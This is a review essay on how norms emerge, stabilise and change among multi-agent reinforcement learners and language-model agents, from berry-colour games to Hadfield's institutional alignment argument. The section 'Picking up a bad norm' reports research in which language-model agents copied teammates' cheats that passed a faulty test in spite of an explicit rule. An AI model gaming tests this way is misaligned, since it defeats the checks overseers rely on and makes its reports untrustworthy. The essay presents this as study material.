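Each agent trains its own classifier on these records. The classifier is a neural network that takes in the image c that the potential shooter saw and outputs Ψ(c), its estimate of the probability of punishment. Let z be 1 if the shooter fired and 0 if it didn't. Over M opportunities, training reduces the cross-entropy loss

L = (1/M) Σ [−z log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))]

This penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the shooter fires, a prediction of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, while a prediction of 0.1 adds about 2.30.

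In a variation described in the appendix, the researchers sample 32 opportunities that ended in punishment and 1,024 that didn't in each round of training, average the loss over each sample separately, and give the two averages equal weight. As a result, a well-trained classifier outputs more than one half for any behaviour that agents punish more often than average, even if they rarely punish it. Suppose agents meet grey and red neighbours equally often and fire at 3 percent of the grey ones and 2 percent of the red ones. The ideal output is then about 0.55 for grey and 0.44 for red, so the classifier would learn a rule against being grey from a difference of one percentage point.

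The internal reward Ω depends on whether the agent's own classifier agrees with its decision to punish:

- Ω = +α if the agent punishes and Ψ ≥ 0.5
- Ω = −β if the agent punishes and Ψ < 0.5
- Ω = 0 if the agent doesn't punish

The penalty β is twice the reward α in the main experiments. The policy receives the classifier's verdict as an input, so the agent can consider it before firing. The agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the sum of the internal and environmental rewards. It learns to enforce the norm from the internal reward, and to comply from the losses it suffers when others punish it. Ignoring a violation carries no penalty, but the agent forgoes the reward α, so it has a reason to punish even when others would do it anyway.

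### Two games in which agents must agree on what to do

Both games combine a start-up problem with a free-rider problem. Early on, working towards a shared goal is pointless because too few others are working towards the same one. Once most agents are contributing, each does better by leaving the work to the rest.

The first game, Allelopathic Harvest, comes from *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020). Vinitsky and colleagues use a version with 16 agents and 384 berry sites. Each site grows red, green or blue berries, and agents can replant it in another colour. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other.

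The chance that a site produces a berry is proportional to the number of sites with the same colour. A colour's total output therefore grows with the square of its share of the map, and a single-colour map produces three times as many berries as one split evenly among three colours. Everyone gains if the group settles on one colour, but each half of the group prefers a different one, and planting takes time that an agent could spend eating.

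In Clean Up with a start-up problem, agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Two types of pollution affect how fast apples grow, and the agents need to clean much more of one type than of the other. If they clean both equally, no apples grow. (The growth formula in the appendix would make the rate almost constant, so it probably contains a mistake.) So the agents must agree on which type to clean, and enough of them must clean it.

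The beam works the same way in both games. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it for up to 50. A second hit while the target is marked takes 10 points from it and removes it for 25 steps. Agents also have a selfish reason to fire, since a frozen rival can't compete for food.

An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted or the pollution it last cleaned, and it can turn grey after eating, so other agents can recognise a likely free-rider without having seen what it did. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to seeing chocolate on the face of a child who has stolen a cookie. The designers still decide which conduct leaves a visible trace, although they no longer decide which conduct is wrong. Because the classifier takes a single image as input, it can learn only norms about what is visible in that image.

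The colours also created an unintended incentive. Once almost all the berries were the same colour, agents had little useful planting left to do, but they kept rapidly recolouring berries so that others wouldn't mistake them for free-riders. The researchers fixed this by making agents less likely to turn grey as the berry colours became more uniform. In Clean Up, an agent turns grey only when it eats its 21st apple in a row.

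### More coordination with as much punishment as before

The researchers compared groups using the Classifier Norm Model with groups of otherwise similar learners, in 20 runs of Allelopathic Harvest and 10 of Clean Up. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour came to cover more than half the sites on average, and the collective return rose. In Clean Up, groups learned to favour one type of pollution, which also raised the collective return. These returns include points agents lost through punishment but not the internal reward.

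Results in Allelopathic Harvest varied widely between runs, which the average does not show. Some groups came close to a single colour, while at least one fell back into complete free-riding. A map with half its sites in one colour and a quarter in each of the others produces only an eighth more berries than an even split, so it would be a small achievement if it were the typical result.

The agents' improvement must have come from a change in whom they punished, because the number of hits stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Clean Up. The researchers measured this change in Allelopathic Harvest by comparing how likely agents of different colours were to be hit. With the Classifier Norm Model, agents had more to gain from taking on the dominant colour instead of staying grey or planting the second most common colour. An agent that learns by trial and error can detect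 these differences.

The 2020 study fits the idea that punishment helps a group coordinate only if agents punish the same things. Its agents could also hit one another with a beam, but they had no classifier or motive to punish as the group did, and they agreed on a colour more thoroughly when Köster and colleagues disabled the beam. The comparison is loose, because the 2020 version had 24 agents and five colours, and a hit removed the target for 200 steps.

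Vinitsky and colleagues also tested whether agents need to know about every sanction. In ten runs of Clean Up, they trained each agent's classifier only on the sanctions that agent had observed. These groups still did better than ordinary learners but worse than groups with full records, perhaps because each classifier had fewer and less representative examples. Current language models have a related weakness. The models that Li and colleagues tested in *NormGym* could sometimes learn from sanctions they received but struggled to learn from those that others received. The best model completed its errands without a violation in 55.3 percent of tests.

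Another test set the internal reward and penalty to 0.9 each, slightly less than the value of an apple. An agent could therefore gain by hitting an innocent rival if that won it one more apple. The collective return fell slightly but stayed above that of ordinary learners.

### The bandwagon effect and the blue berries

The classifiers have no information about which norm would be best for the group. Agents first act almost at random, so by chance they hit neighbours of some colours slightly more often than others. The classifiers learn this difference, and the internal reward then leads agents to repeat it more consistently. This gives the classifiers clearer evidence, and agents learn to avoid the colours that attract punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

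Avoiding punishment gives agents an immediate benefit from planting the same colour as others, even before many are doing so, which solves the start-up problem. But the effect can strengthen a bad pattern as easily as a good one. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and punish free-riders, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved. Several groups ended up with mostly blue berries, although every agent prefers either red or green.

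The payoffs help explain why a group would stay with an all-blue map. If agents eat whatever ripens, an all-blue map gives each of them more than twice the reward of an even mix of colours, because the extra berries more than make up for the loss of favourites. An all-red map would be better still for half the group and no worse for the other half, but to reach it the agents would have to pass through a mixed map, where their rewards are lower.

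Let x be the share of sites that they have changed from blue to red. Relative to what it earned on the all-blue map, an agent that prefers red earns

(1 − x)² + 2x²

When a third of the sites are red, even the agents that want the change have lost a third of their income, and they break even only when two thirds of the sites are red. If x is the share of sites that are red, an agent that prefers green earns (1 − x)² + x², which stays below 1 until the change is complete. The group would therefore have trouble leaving blue even without the norm's punishment of those who plant red.

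Some of the mostly blue groups drifted slightly late in training. Vinitsky and colleagues think this may be because no agent prefers blue. They don't report any group switching completely to a better colour. They also warn that in other games, agents of this kind might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms.

The researchers say they can't fully explain how the model selects and stabilises an equilibrium. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) offers an account of how norms can emerge through correlated equilibria, in which agents base their choices on a shared signal.

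### Why the researchers froze the norm

All the main results depend on stopping the classifiers from learning partway through training. The main text puts this freeze at 50 million steps, but the appendix gives 50 million for Clean Up and 100 million for Allelopathic Harvest. The researchers chose the time by finding when the classifiers' accuracy, averaged over punished and unpunished cases, passed 90 percent in a run without the freeze. After the freeze, each agent's classification of what deserves punishment stays fixed, but its behaviour can still change, including whom it punishes and how well it complies.

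Vinitsky and colleagues left the classifiers unfrozen in ten runs of Clean Up. The collective return rose sharply, then quickly decayed. They couldn't establish why, but they suggest two explanations.

One possible explanation is that agents stop free-riding sooner than they stop firing at each other. They still fire at random now and then, and with few free-riders left, they mostly hit cooperators. The classifiers then learn that the group punishes cooperation. Giving equal weight to punished and unpunished cases could make this worse. If nearly everyone cooperates and is fired at randomly, a classifier's ideal output is one half for every agent, so small accidental differences could push its actual output to either side of the threshold.

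The other explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned because its recent training data no longer contain examples of it. Once agents stop doing something, the classifiers receive no more examples of others punishing it. They may then stop classifying it as a violation, and the behaviour can return unpunished. The harvester in the LIO experiment may have lost the ability to tell good cleaning from bad in the same way. Li and colleagues avoid the problem in *NormGym* by including at least one background agent that breaks the rule in every learning episode.

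Both explanations suggest that a norm can weaken when everyone follows it, because there is then little evidence of what the rule is. The berry agents avoided this problem because the environment kept marking violators, so the agents could punish them without remembering which berries were taboo.

### A frozen norm when circumstances change

Freezing protects a norm from being forgotten, but it would probably make the norm harder to replace. Suppose a Clean Up group has learned to clean red pollution and punish agents that clean the other type. After the freeze, the apples begin to depend on cleaning the other type. An agent that discovers this and switches takes on the colour the group punishes. Others earn an internal reward of 1 for hitting it, as much as they get for an apple, and a second hit takes 10 points from it. If an agent tries to punish those who keep cleaning red pollution,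 it loses 2 points of internal reward each time.

The group might still change if the rewards of the new arrangement outweighed these losses. But the agents would have to act against their own classifiers, which would still label the behaviour the group now needed as disapproved. Without the freeze, the classifiers could learn the new norm, but in the experiment, groups with unfrozen classifiers couldn't maintain a useful norm even when the game's rules stayed the same.

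Vinitsky and colleagues didn't test either kind of group with a change in payoffs, so any claim about how each would respond is a prediction. They also didn't try a compromise, such as keeping old examples of punishment in the training data or unfreezing the classifiers when returns fall. If forgetting is the main problem, keeping old examples might prevent it, though a group would eventually have to discard them to abandon the old norm.

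The 2020 study by Köster and colleagues offers some evidence about how conventions change without a classifier. In longer training runs, they divided 24 agents into groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 that preferred different colours. At first, each group planted its own favourite. Later, the agents that preferred blue, then those that preferred yellow, began planting red, the largest group's favourite. These learners can therefore adopt a new convention, even one that goes against their own preferences.

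But they did so slowly. In another setting, the researchers drew the 24 players at random from 12 trained networks, so the most popular colour could differ from one episode to the next. A group that adapted quickly would have planted a different colour depending on who was present, but the agents didn't learn to do this. Köster and colleagues compare such conventions to two people rowing a boat, who have to find a new rhythm by trial and error when the wind changes.

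### Norms that a group keeps because they pay

Agents following a bandwagon can settle on a poor norm because nothing compares it with the alternatives. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) adds such a comparison. In its simulation, individuals learn which job to do, while a separate search tries different norms and keeps those that raise the group's average payoff.

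Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) first described the simulation in a preprint, *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*. The simulation places 100 individuals on a 10 by 10 grid, where each interacts with eight neighbours. On every step, each individual chooses a role, and it learns which roles bring the most reward through a simple form of Q-learning.

After the environment has given out rewards, neighbours sanction one another according to a table. Each entry is a rule for how much reward someone in one role should give to, or take from, someone in another. With four roles there are 16 possible rules. One individual gains whatever the other loses, so unlike the beams, these sanctions don't destroy reward.

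Individuals can't refuse to sanction. Yaman and colleagues justify this by assuming that a further norm requires everyone to take part. The second-order free-rider problem therefore can't arise in the simulation, and individuals have to learn only how to respond to sanctions.

The search for a norm starts from a random table and repeats three steps:

1. It changes the table slightly by adjusting amounts or by adding or deleting rules.
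2. It lets a group learn under the new table for a whole lifetime, several times over to reduce the role of luck.
3. It keeps the new table if the score R − λK is higher than before, where R is the average payoff, K is the number of rules and λ sets the penalty for each rule.

The researchers interpret this as competition between groups with different cultures, though they simulate only one group at a time. They no longer write the rules, but they still decide how to score them. A norm like the preference for blue berries would last only until the search found one that scored higher.

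### Paying for unpaid work

In one game, settlement maintenance, agents can hunt, forage, clean or serve as soldiers. Hunting earns a higher reward than foraging only if enough neighbours also hunt. Cleaning and soldiering earn no reward, although waste and attacks can eliminate everyone's rewards. Without sanctions, self-interested agents all became foragers.

The researchers ran the search 30 times in each of five environments. With no waste, no attacks and λ = 0.2, every run ended with a single rule: either hunters took something from foragers, or foragers gave something to hunters. Both solve the start-up problem by rewarding the first hunters. With everyone hunting, the group reached the maximum average payoff of 6.

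When waste was heavy, a second rule appeared. In one of the resulting norms, each hunter takes 1.45 from each neighbouring forager and gives 0.60 to each neighbouring cleaner. A cleaner surrounded by eight successful hunters receives 4.8. If the cleaner stopped cleaning and no other cleaner was nearby, waste would build up until it cancelled out even a successful hunter's income of 6. The payments therefore make cleaning worthwhile for a self-interested individual.

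The second game, common pasture, was harder. Herders can graze greedily or considerately, and in some environments workers can help the grass grow back. With a penalty on the number of rules, only 4 of 30 searches found a successful norm in one environment and 7 of 30 in another. Across both games, groups with sanctions came closer to the results of a central search that assigned every role directly than selfish or altruistic learners did.

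The penalty also removes rules that don't raise the average payoff. In a pasture where grass never grew back, no norm could help, and the number of rules fell to zero. This result doesn't count against silly rules, because they had no way to be useful here. Individuals sanction automatically, so they don't need practice at punishing or information about whether their neighbours will punish.

### Separate environments instead of a changing one

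Yaman and colleagues found different norms for different environments, but they ran a new search for each, so no group had to replace an established norm after its environment changed. The results show which norms suit which conditions, but not how a group would move from one norm to another.

Some changes might be fairly easy, because the norms for settlements with waste or attacks often contained the rule for the peaceful, clean settlement plus one or two more. A group that suddenly faced waste could therefore keep its old rule and add one that pays cleaners. But individuals can't add that rule themselves. The group would have to wait for the search to produce it, and each attempt requires a fresh round of lifetime learning.

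A group might also lose rules it would need again, because the search used by Yaman and colleagues deletes any rule that nobody has used. They write that rules about soldiers can persist in a culture's memory when there are no soldiers, but under this search a settlement at peace for long enough would lose its rule for paying soldiers and have to rediscover it when attacks resumed. An unfrozen classifier may similarly forget how to respond to a violation that no longer occurs.

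The preprint includes one test of norms under conditions they hadn't evolved for, though it changes the learners instead of the environment. Yaman and colleagues took norms that had evolved among individuals with a learning rate of 0.1 and gave them to slower and faster learners. With a rate of 0.01, most groups reached similar results but took longer. With a rate of 0.5, most did worse, possibly because individuals committed to a role before exploring enough alternatives. When the researchers evolved new norms for each of these rates, the groups again did about as well as the originals. A norm can therefore become less effective when individuals learn at a different speed, even if the environment's payoffs stay the same.

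## Rules that agents can read or infer, 2024–2026

None of the groups described so far could replace a rule deliberately. Hadfield and collaborators have proposed displaying the rule where every agent can consult it. Agents would learn to enforce whatever rule is currently displayed, so a group could change its rule by changing the display. Other researchers give agents explicit hypotheses about rules, which the agents can revise after a few observations.

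### A visible rule in the berry game

*Altared Environments* (2024), a preliminary workshop paper, tests the first idea in Allelopathic Harvest, the game in which berries ripen fastest when all are the same colour. As in the version used by Vinitsky and colleagues, half of the 16 agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and an agent's colour shows which berry it last planted, while grey means it may be free-riding.

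Agents can fire a beam that takes 10 points from its target. The three conditions differ in what the shooter gets and what it can see:

| Condition | Shooter hits a red agent | Shooter hits any other agent | Is the rule visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | 0 | 0 | There is no rule |
| Hidden rule | −10 | +10 | No |
| Altar | −10 | +10 | Yes |

The altar is a three-by-three patch in the middle of the map that shows a picture of red berries. Each agent has a memory slot that stays empty until the agent steps on the altar, which copies the picture into the slot. The agent has to learn how the picture relates to the points it wins or loses by punishing.

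A correct hit earns as much as ten ordinary berries. If q is the share of hits that land on agents that aren't red, the average gain per hit is 20q − 10, which is positive when q is above one half. If red, green, blue and grey agents are equally common early in training, an agent that fires at anyone gains 5 points per hit on average. Once nine in ten agents are red, it loses 8. Agents can therefore punish almost indiscriminately at first, but later they have to pick out the agents that aren't red.

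The free-sanctioning group never settled on a colour. The hidden-rule and altar groups both passed 95 percent monoculture, but the altar group was ahead throughout training and earned more. Reward here counts berries eaten and points lost to sanctions, but not what agents gained or lost by punishing others, so the altar group's higher reward doesn't simply reflect the bonus for punishing.

Incorrect punishment became rarer in both groups. In the group with the altar, correct punishment kept increasing, and agents kept punishing free-riders after the map turned red. The hidden-rule group largely stopped punishing, although several of its agents were still free-riding or planting other colours. Free-riding does little harm at that stage because there is hardly any useful planting left to do. Continued enforcement would matter more if the group began to drift towards another colour.

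### An altar whose message never changes

The altar showed red in every reported run, so an agent could ignore it, learn from its rewards to hit anyone who isn't red, and still punish correctly every time. The paper conjectures that seeing the altar helps agents connect the norm with the right punishment, but an altar that never changes colour adds no information about which colour to punish. The altar might instead have drawn agents to the middle of the map, where they met more often and got more practice. The difference could also be due to chance, since the paper reports no statistical test. A control group with a blank altar would help separate these explanations.

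The altar should be far more useful if its colour varied between episodes. The agents' networks have only fully connected layers, so apart from the memory slot they retain nothing from earlier steps. A hidden-rule agent therefore couldn't use the result of its last shot to work out the current episode's rule, whereas an altar agent could walk to the middle, see green and spare the green agents.

A change during an episode would be harder to handle because the old picture stays in the slot until the agent steps on the altar again, and agents trained with a constant message have never had a reason to check it again.

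*Altared Environments* leaves altars with changing content to future research, but predicts that agents that have learned to recognise an altar will adapt quickly in new environments. In *Current Research*, Hadfield describes a project to train agents that look for such an institution wherever they are, with content that varies, but gives no results. In the 2025 talk, Hadfield suggested that learning a group's norms may be too hard without such infrastructure, especially where there are many silly rules. There appears to be no published experiment in which the altar's content changes, so the prediction of quick adaptation remains a conjecture.

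### Inferring rules from what others do

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024), agents learn norms without sanctions. Each agent assumes that everyone else follows a shared set of norms and infers which ones by watching. The environment has apple fields, marked territories and a river that needs cleaning, and each agent has one of three roles. A norm can be a prohibition, such as a ban on entering other agents' apple patches, or an obligation with a deadline, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 percent dirty.

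Each agent starts with a list of 68 possible norms and a probability for each. When it sees another agent take action a in state s, it updates its probability for norm v:

P_new(v) ∝ P_old(v) × π(a | s, v)

Here π(a | s, v) is the probability of action a in state s if norm v were in force. The observer computes this by planning from the other agent's position. It calculates the value Qᵛ(s, a) of each action for an agent that respects the norm, and assumes that agents choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Qᵛ(s, a)), so better actions are more likely but mistakes remain possible.

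A made-up example shows how quickly an observer can infer a norm. Suppose a neighbour can either take an apple from another agent's territory or walk around the territory. Walking around has a value of 1, and taking the apple has a value of 2 if no norm forbids it and −1 if one does. The neighbour will walk around with probability 0.27 without the norm and 0.88 with it. An observer that starts out giving the norm a 5 percent chance will raise that to 15 percent after seeing one neighbour walk around, and to 95 percent after seeing five. If it then sees one theft, its belief drops to 76 percent.

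Oldenburg and Tan placed one newcomer among three experienced agents that practised five norms. The newcomer learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn from sanctions by trial and error need millions. But the newcomer had a large head start over the berry agents, which began with pixels and random behaviour. The newcomer began with a list of candidate norms and a reasonably accurate model of its world, and the researchers gave it an internal penalty for breaking any norm it believed was in force.

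The newcomer also inferred too many norms. By the end, it had found 83 percent of the real norms, but only 32 percent of the norms it had accepted were real. For example, it inferred that no agent may move when the river is more than 55 percent dirty, because regular cleaning meant it never observed an agent moving in those conditions.

The newcomer made the opposite mistake about the farmers' obligation to pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the newcomer tended to infer that there was no such obligation. Its average belief in the obligation reached only 0.4.

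### Passing norms on as members are replaced

In another experiment, the population changes while the payoffs stay the same. Six agents, two in each role, live for a fixed number of steps. When one dies, a newcomer with weak beliefs about every norm takes over its role. Three of the first six agents already know the norms.

The prohibition on eating too many apples passed down the generations even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations disappeared even when they lived for 600. All six agents can demonstrate a general prohibition, while a young cleaner has only one older cleaner to learn from. The agents in this experiment also chose which norms to follow every ten steps, partly at random, so a cleaner could stop halfway through the job and leave others with even less evidence that cleaners have a duty.

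The Bayesian agents learn from compliance, whereas agents with the Classifier Norm Model learn only from decisions to punish. The Bayesian agents therefore keep getting evidence of a prohibition even when everyone obeys it.

That evidence shows only that others follow a rule, not that the rule is still useful. If the river stopped affecting the apples, agents that believed it was their duty to clean would keep cleaning, and newcomers would learn to clean from them.

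Useless norms can also arise where no norms existed before. Oldenburg and Tan put three learners together with no established norms, and the learners converged on a shared set by tentatively following some norms and watching one another. Many of these norms were silly rules. Oldenburg and Tan attribute this to the internal penalty for violations, which can stabilise inefficient or even harmful norms. They note that people can also ask what a norm is for and adapt it, an ability they did not build into these agents.

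### Working out whom the group follows

A visible rule doesn't help a newcomer who doesn't know whether anyone obeys it. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) tested whether a single agent built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could find this out. The agent arrives in a village where it can harvest five kinds of fruit. One or more chieftains announce which fruit to pick, and scripted villagers criticise those who pick the wrong one.

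The normative module is an add-on that directs the agent's attention to criticism. Before the agent acts, the language model predicts whether the village would criticise a choice and whether each chieftain would. The Weighted Majority Algorithm, a standard method, gives every chieftain a weight and reduces it when the chieftain's judgment disagrees with the village's. The agent can then use the most reliable chieftain's judgment to decide what to pick.

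The first experiment had one chieftain, whom the villagers ignored. The newcomer still often picked the chieftain's apples when only one villager was present, but practically stopped when there were five. An agent without the module kept picking many apples despite the criticism.

In the second experiment, the villagers followed one of several chieftains. The agent with the module picked that chieftain's fruit at least 90 percent of the time in every setting, while the agent without it often failed to settle on the right fruit. The researchers ran each setting three times.

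These tests don't show whether the newcomer helps the village, because they don't model the payoffs from the harvest. An agent that copied its neighbours would also have picked the right fruit. Having the chieftain switch from apples to plums would distinguish copying from following the chieftain. An agent that follows the chieftain would switch at once, while one that has learned to pick apples would switch only after seeing others do so or being criticised. The published results cover only chieftains who ask for apples.

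A change in who has authority could take longer to learn. Suppose the algorithm halves a chieftain's weight after every mistake. If Ana has been right ten times and Ben has been wrong ten times, Ben's weight is about a thousandth of Ana's. If the village then transfers its loyalty to Ben, Ana has to be wrong ten times before their weights are equal.

### The case for reading norms instead of storing them

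Developers usually align AI systems by training them on people's judgments or on a written set of principles. Hadfield argues that systems also need to be able to learn what an unfamiliar group approves of when they join it, as people can. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay by Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the fullest version of this argument.

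The argument starts from the fact that no one can write complete instructions. In the talk, Hadfield compares a robot and a worker, both rewarded for every box they carry across a room. When a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward covers only boxes. The worker walks around it, knowing that an employer may deduct the damage from their pay and that other people may think less of them. Law and social norms supply the terms that the worker's contract leaves out.

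A longer list of norms would not solve the problem, because norms change and people disagree about how they apply. Hadfield gives the example of mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic, when expectations shifted repeatedly. An agent that knows the official rules also has to watch whom people punish, because in Hadfield and Weingast's theory, a rule governs behaviour only if people expect others to punish violations.

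The essay's strongest point is that a group taking its rules from a recognised institution can change a rule without losing its ability to enforce it. After a legislature makes seatbelts compulsory, people don't need years of trial and error to learn that others now disapprove of driving without one, because they can expect others to follow the legislature too. The groups in the earlier experiments had no such shared source of rules. With one, a group could reach a new equilibrium without a period in which nobody knows what to punish.

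Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell define two properties that agents would need. Normative competence is the ability to detect sanctions, connect them with the behaviour that caused them and adjust. By their measure, a competent agent does almost as well, across a range of possible groups, as an ideal agent that already knows each group's rules and how its members respond to violations. A competent agent might still break rules whenever nobody would punish it, so they add a second property, normative compliance. They measure it by how many more punishable acts an agent commits than it would under the group's equilibrium behaviour, whether or not anyone punishes those acts.

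If agents can learn a rule only by breaking it, even the best learner will fall short of the ideal agent. The essay offers dense sets of rules and clear institutions as possible remedies, though its claim about dense rules is only a hypothesis. To make institutions clear to AI agents, it proposes that bodies such as citizen assemblies or juries maintain written standards and an online service that classifies doubtful cases. These would work like an altar whose content changes.

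After the talk, an audience member asked whether training could extract the model of society's norms that each person has. Hadfield agreed that people have such a model but said an agent can't rely on a stored copy, because institutions and other people's behaviour keep changing. Another audience member worried that institutions that include AI agents might drift away from human interests. Hadfield answered that following institutions is different from helping to run them.

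The essay's proposal that AI agents help enforce norms, for instance by refusing to do business with violators, makes that answer less reassuring. If norms depend on who enforces them, a large population of AI enforcers would have some influence over which norms survive.

### How far the evidence supports it

There is good evidence that current models can follow an unfamiliar rule once they know it. In *NormGym*, the test in which a newcomer runs errands under a hidden rule, Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished without a violation in 44.0 percent of tests. When they gave it the rule, that rose to 90.7 percent. Stating rules where agents can read them would therefore remove much of the difficulty.

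Models are much worse at inferring rules from behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. It then saw other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but gave up the rule only after receiving a penalty for one of its own moves. A Bayesian observer like Oldenburg and Tan's would probably have dropped the rule after a few such moves.

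Li and colleagues trained a small model on some of the rules and tested it on different rules of the same type. Its success rate rose from zero to 13.7 percent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others. The hidden rule never changes during a run, so *NormGym* tests whether an agent can join a group, not whether it notices when the group's rule changes.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites research by Mathew, Hadfield and colleagues among the Turkana, pastoralists in Kenya. Turkana elders can decide how to classify new situations, but they have little or no power to change long-standing norms that people learned from one another. An altar may therefore work better for new problems than for replacing an established custom.

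### Picking up a bad norm

Agents that learn from a group's behaviour can also learn to break rules. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave language-model agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass that test. Some agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, including whether an automatic check had accepted it.

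In teams of agents built on one OpenAI model, 94 percent of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 472* a DeepMind experiment with 100 agents in which cheating also spread and other agents later objected, both without outside intervention. According to Vaid, the agents that reported the cheat lacked the tools to stop it from spreading.

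A rejected cheat can still be useful to an agent, because it shows how to pass a test that honest code fails. Violators in the berry experiment were punished by losing points and learned from the loss, whereas Vaid's agents saw rejection as a label on someone else's work, and their underlying models didn't change. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent.

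The result also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted.

A reminder of the rule worked much better when the cheat had no official approval. Vaid had an honest agent post a warning in the team's chat that named both the faulty test and the rule against cheating. After the warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82 percent when the record showed it as accepted.

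## What happens when payoffs or rules change during learning

In most of the experiments so far, the payoffs and the harmful acts stayed the same throughout training. Several other studies change something during training, such as the size of the rewards, the rule in force, the supply of food or the members of the group. After some of these changes, the old behaviour still works as well as before, so the agents only have to maintain it. Other changes require new behaviour, and researchers have tested these much less.

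### Fixed payments and growing rewards

Altmann and colleagues studied rewards that grow or shrink while the dilemma behind them stays the same. A worn sensor might report smaller and smaller rewards for the same apple, for example, or rising demand might make every apple worth more. Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent earns:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
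| Cooperate | −1 | −3 |
| Defect | 0 | −2 |

Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other agent does, although both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

In an earlier method called Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), agents try to correct this by exchanging tokens of a fixed value x. Mutual cooperation then earns each agent −1 + 2x, while a lone defector gets −x and its victim −3 + x. With x = 1, cooperation is at least as good as defection whatever the other agent does. If every payoff is ten times as large, x has to be 10. With a token of 1, an agent facing a defector gets −29 by cooperating and −20 by defecting, so it defects.

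Agents trained with LIO cooperated in the original game but not after the payoffs changed, because the size of LIO's learned payments depends on the size of the rewards. Agents with inequity aversion did not cooperate at either payoff scale. Their penalties grow with the payoffs, but with the weights that Hughes and colleagues used, a lone defector still gets −0.15 after its guilt penalty, which is more than the −1 for cooperating.

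### How DRIVE sets the payment

The method that Altmann and colleagues propose, Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE), has no fixed payment. After every step, neighbouring agents exchange messages:

1. Agent i checks whether the step went at least as well as it expected, by calculating uᵢ + γV(next situation) − V(present situation). Here uᵢ is its reward and V is its own estimate of future return. If the result is zero or more, it sends uᵢ to its neighbours as a request.
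2. Each neighbour j compares the request with ūⱼ, its own average reward so far in the current stretch of training, and sends back the difference Δᵢⱼ = ūⱼ − uᵢ.
3. Both agents adjust the reward they learn from.

The adjusted reward is

uᵢ(DRIVE) = uᵢ − min Δⱼᵢ + min Δᵢⱼ

The first minimum runs over the requests that agent i received, and the second over the responses to its own request. Each term is zero if the agent received no messages of that kind. Because the formula takes the minimum response, the neighbour with the lowest average reward determines how much a defector loses.

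Suppose one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator. The defector earns 0 and sends that number as its request. The cooperator's average is −3, so it responds with −3 − 0 = −3. The defector then learns from a reward of 0 − 3 = −3, and the cooperator from −3 + 3 = 0. If both agents behave alike, the differences are zero in the long run and nothing changes. The agents therefore learn from this game:

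| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | 0 |
| Defect | −3 | −2 |

Cooperating now earns 2 more whatever the other agent does.

The full swap requires the victim's average to have fallen to −3. If the two have cooperated for a long time, the victim's average is still about −1 at the first defection. The victim responds with −1, and the defector ends up with −1, the same as if it had cooperated. A single defection therefore brings almost no penalty, but the penalty grows as the victim's average falls. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that one unlucky step would not trigger a large transfer.

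### Why scaling and shifting make no difference

Suppose that in some stretch of training every reward r becomes cr + b, where c is positive. The order of the four payoffs stays the same, because every difference between them is multiplied by c. The responses scale in the same way:

(cūⱼ + b) − (cuᵢ + b) = c(ūⱼ − uᵢ) = cΔᵢⱼ

The adjusted reward therefore becomes c times its old value plus b.

The last step depends on how the agents learn. They normalise each return G by subtracting the mean μ and dividing by the standard deviation σ:

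(G − μ) / σ

The shift raises G and μ by the same amount, and the factor c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so both cancel. The agents therefore make the same updates they would have made without the change.

Ordinary learners with normalised returns are equally unaffected by such changes, but they keep defecting. Using a fixed token removes this protection because the token doesn't grow with c, whereas DRIVE's payments do. The proof requires c and b to be the same for every agent. It doesn't cover a sensor that stops registering rewards above some maximum, or a change that affects only some situations.

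### Four schedules of change

Altmann and colleagues tested the methods in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the apple commons with 12 agents, and a game called Coin with two or four agents. In Coin, an agent earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin has another agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. With two players, each earns an average of 0.5 per step if both take only their own coins, and 0 if both take coins of both colours. If only one agent takes coins of both colours, it earns 1.5 and the other loses 0.5.

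The researchers trained every method 20 times for 4,000 rounds of ten episodes. Four schedules changed the rewards along the way:

| Schedule | Multiplier on rewards | Effect on DRIVE | Effect on MATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | From 1 to 5 | Little | Less cooperation, except in the apple commons |
| Decay | From 1 to about 0.02 | Little | Less cooperation |
| Jumps | From 10 to 13 in steps of 1 | Little | Less cooperation |
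| Shrinking waves | Between 0 and a falling peak | Brief dips, then recovery | Dips without recovery |

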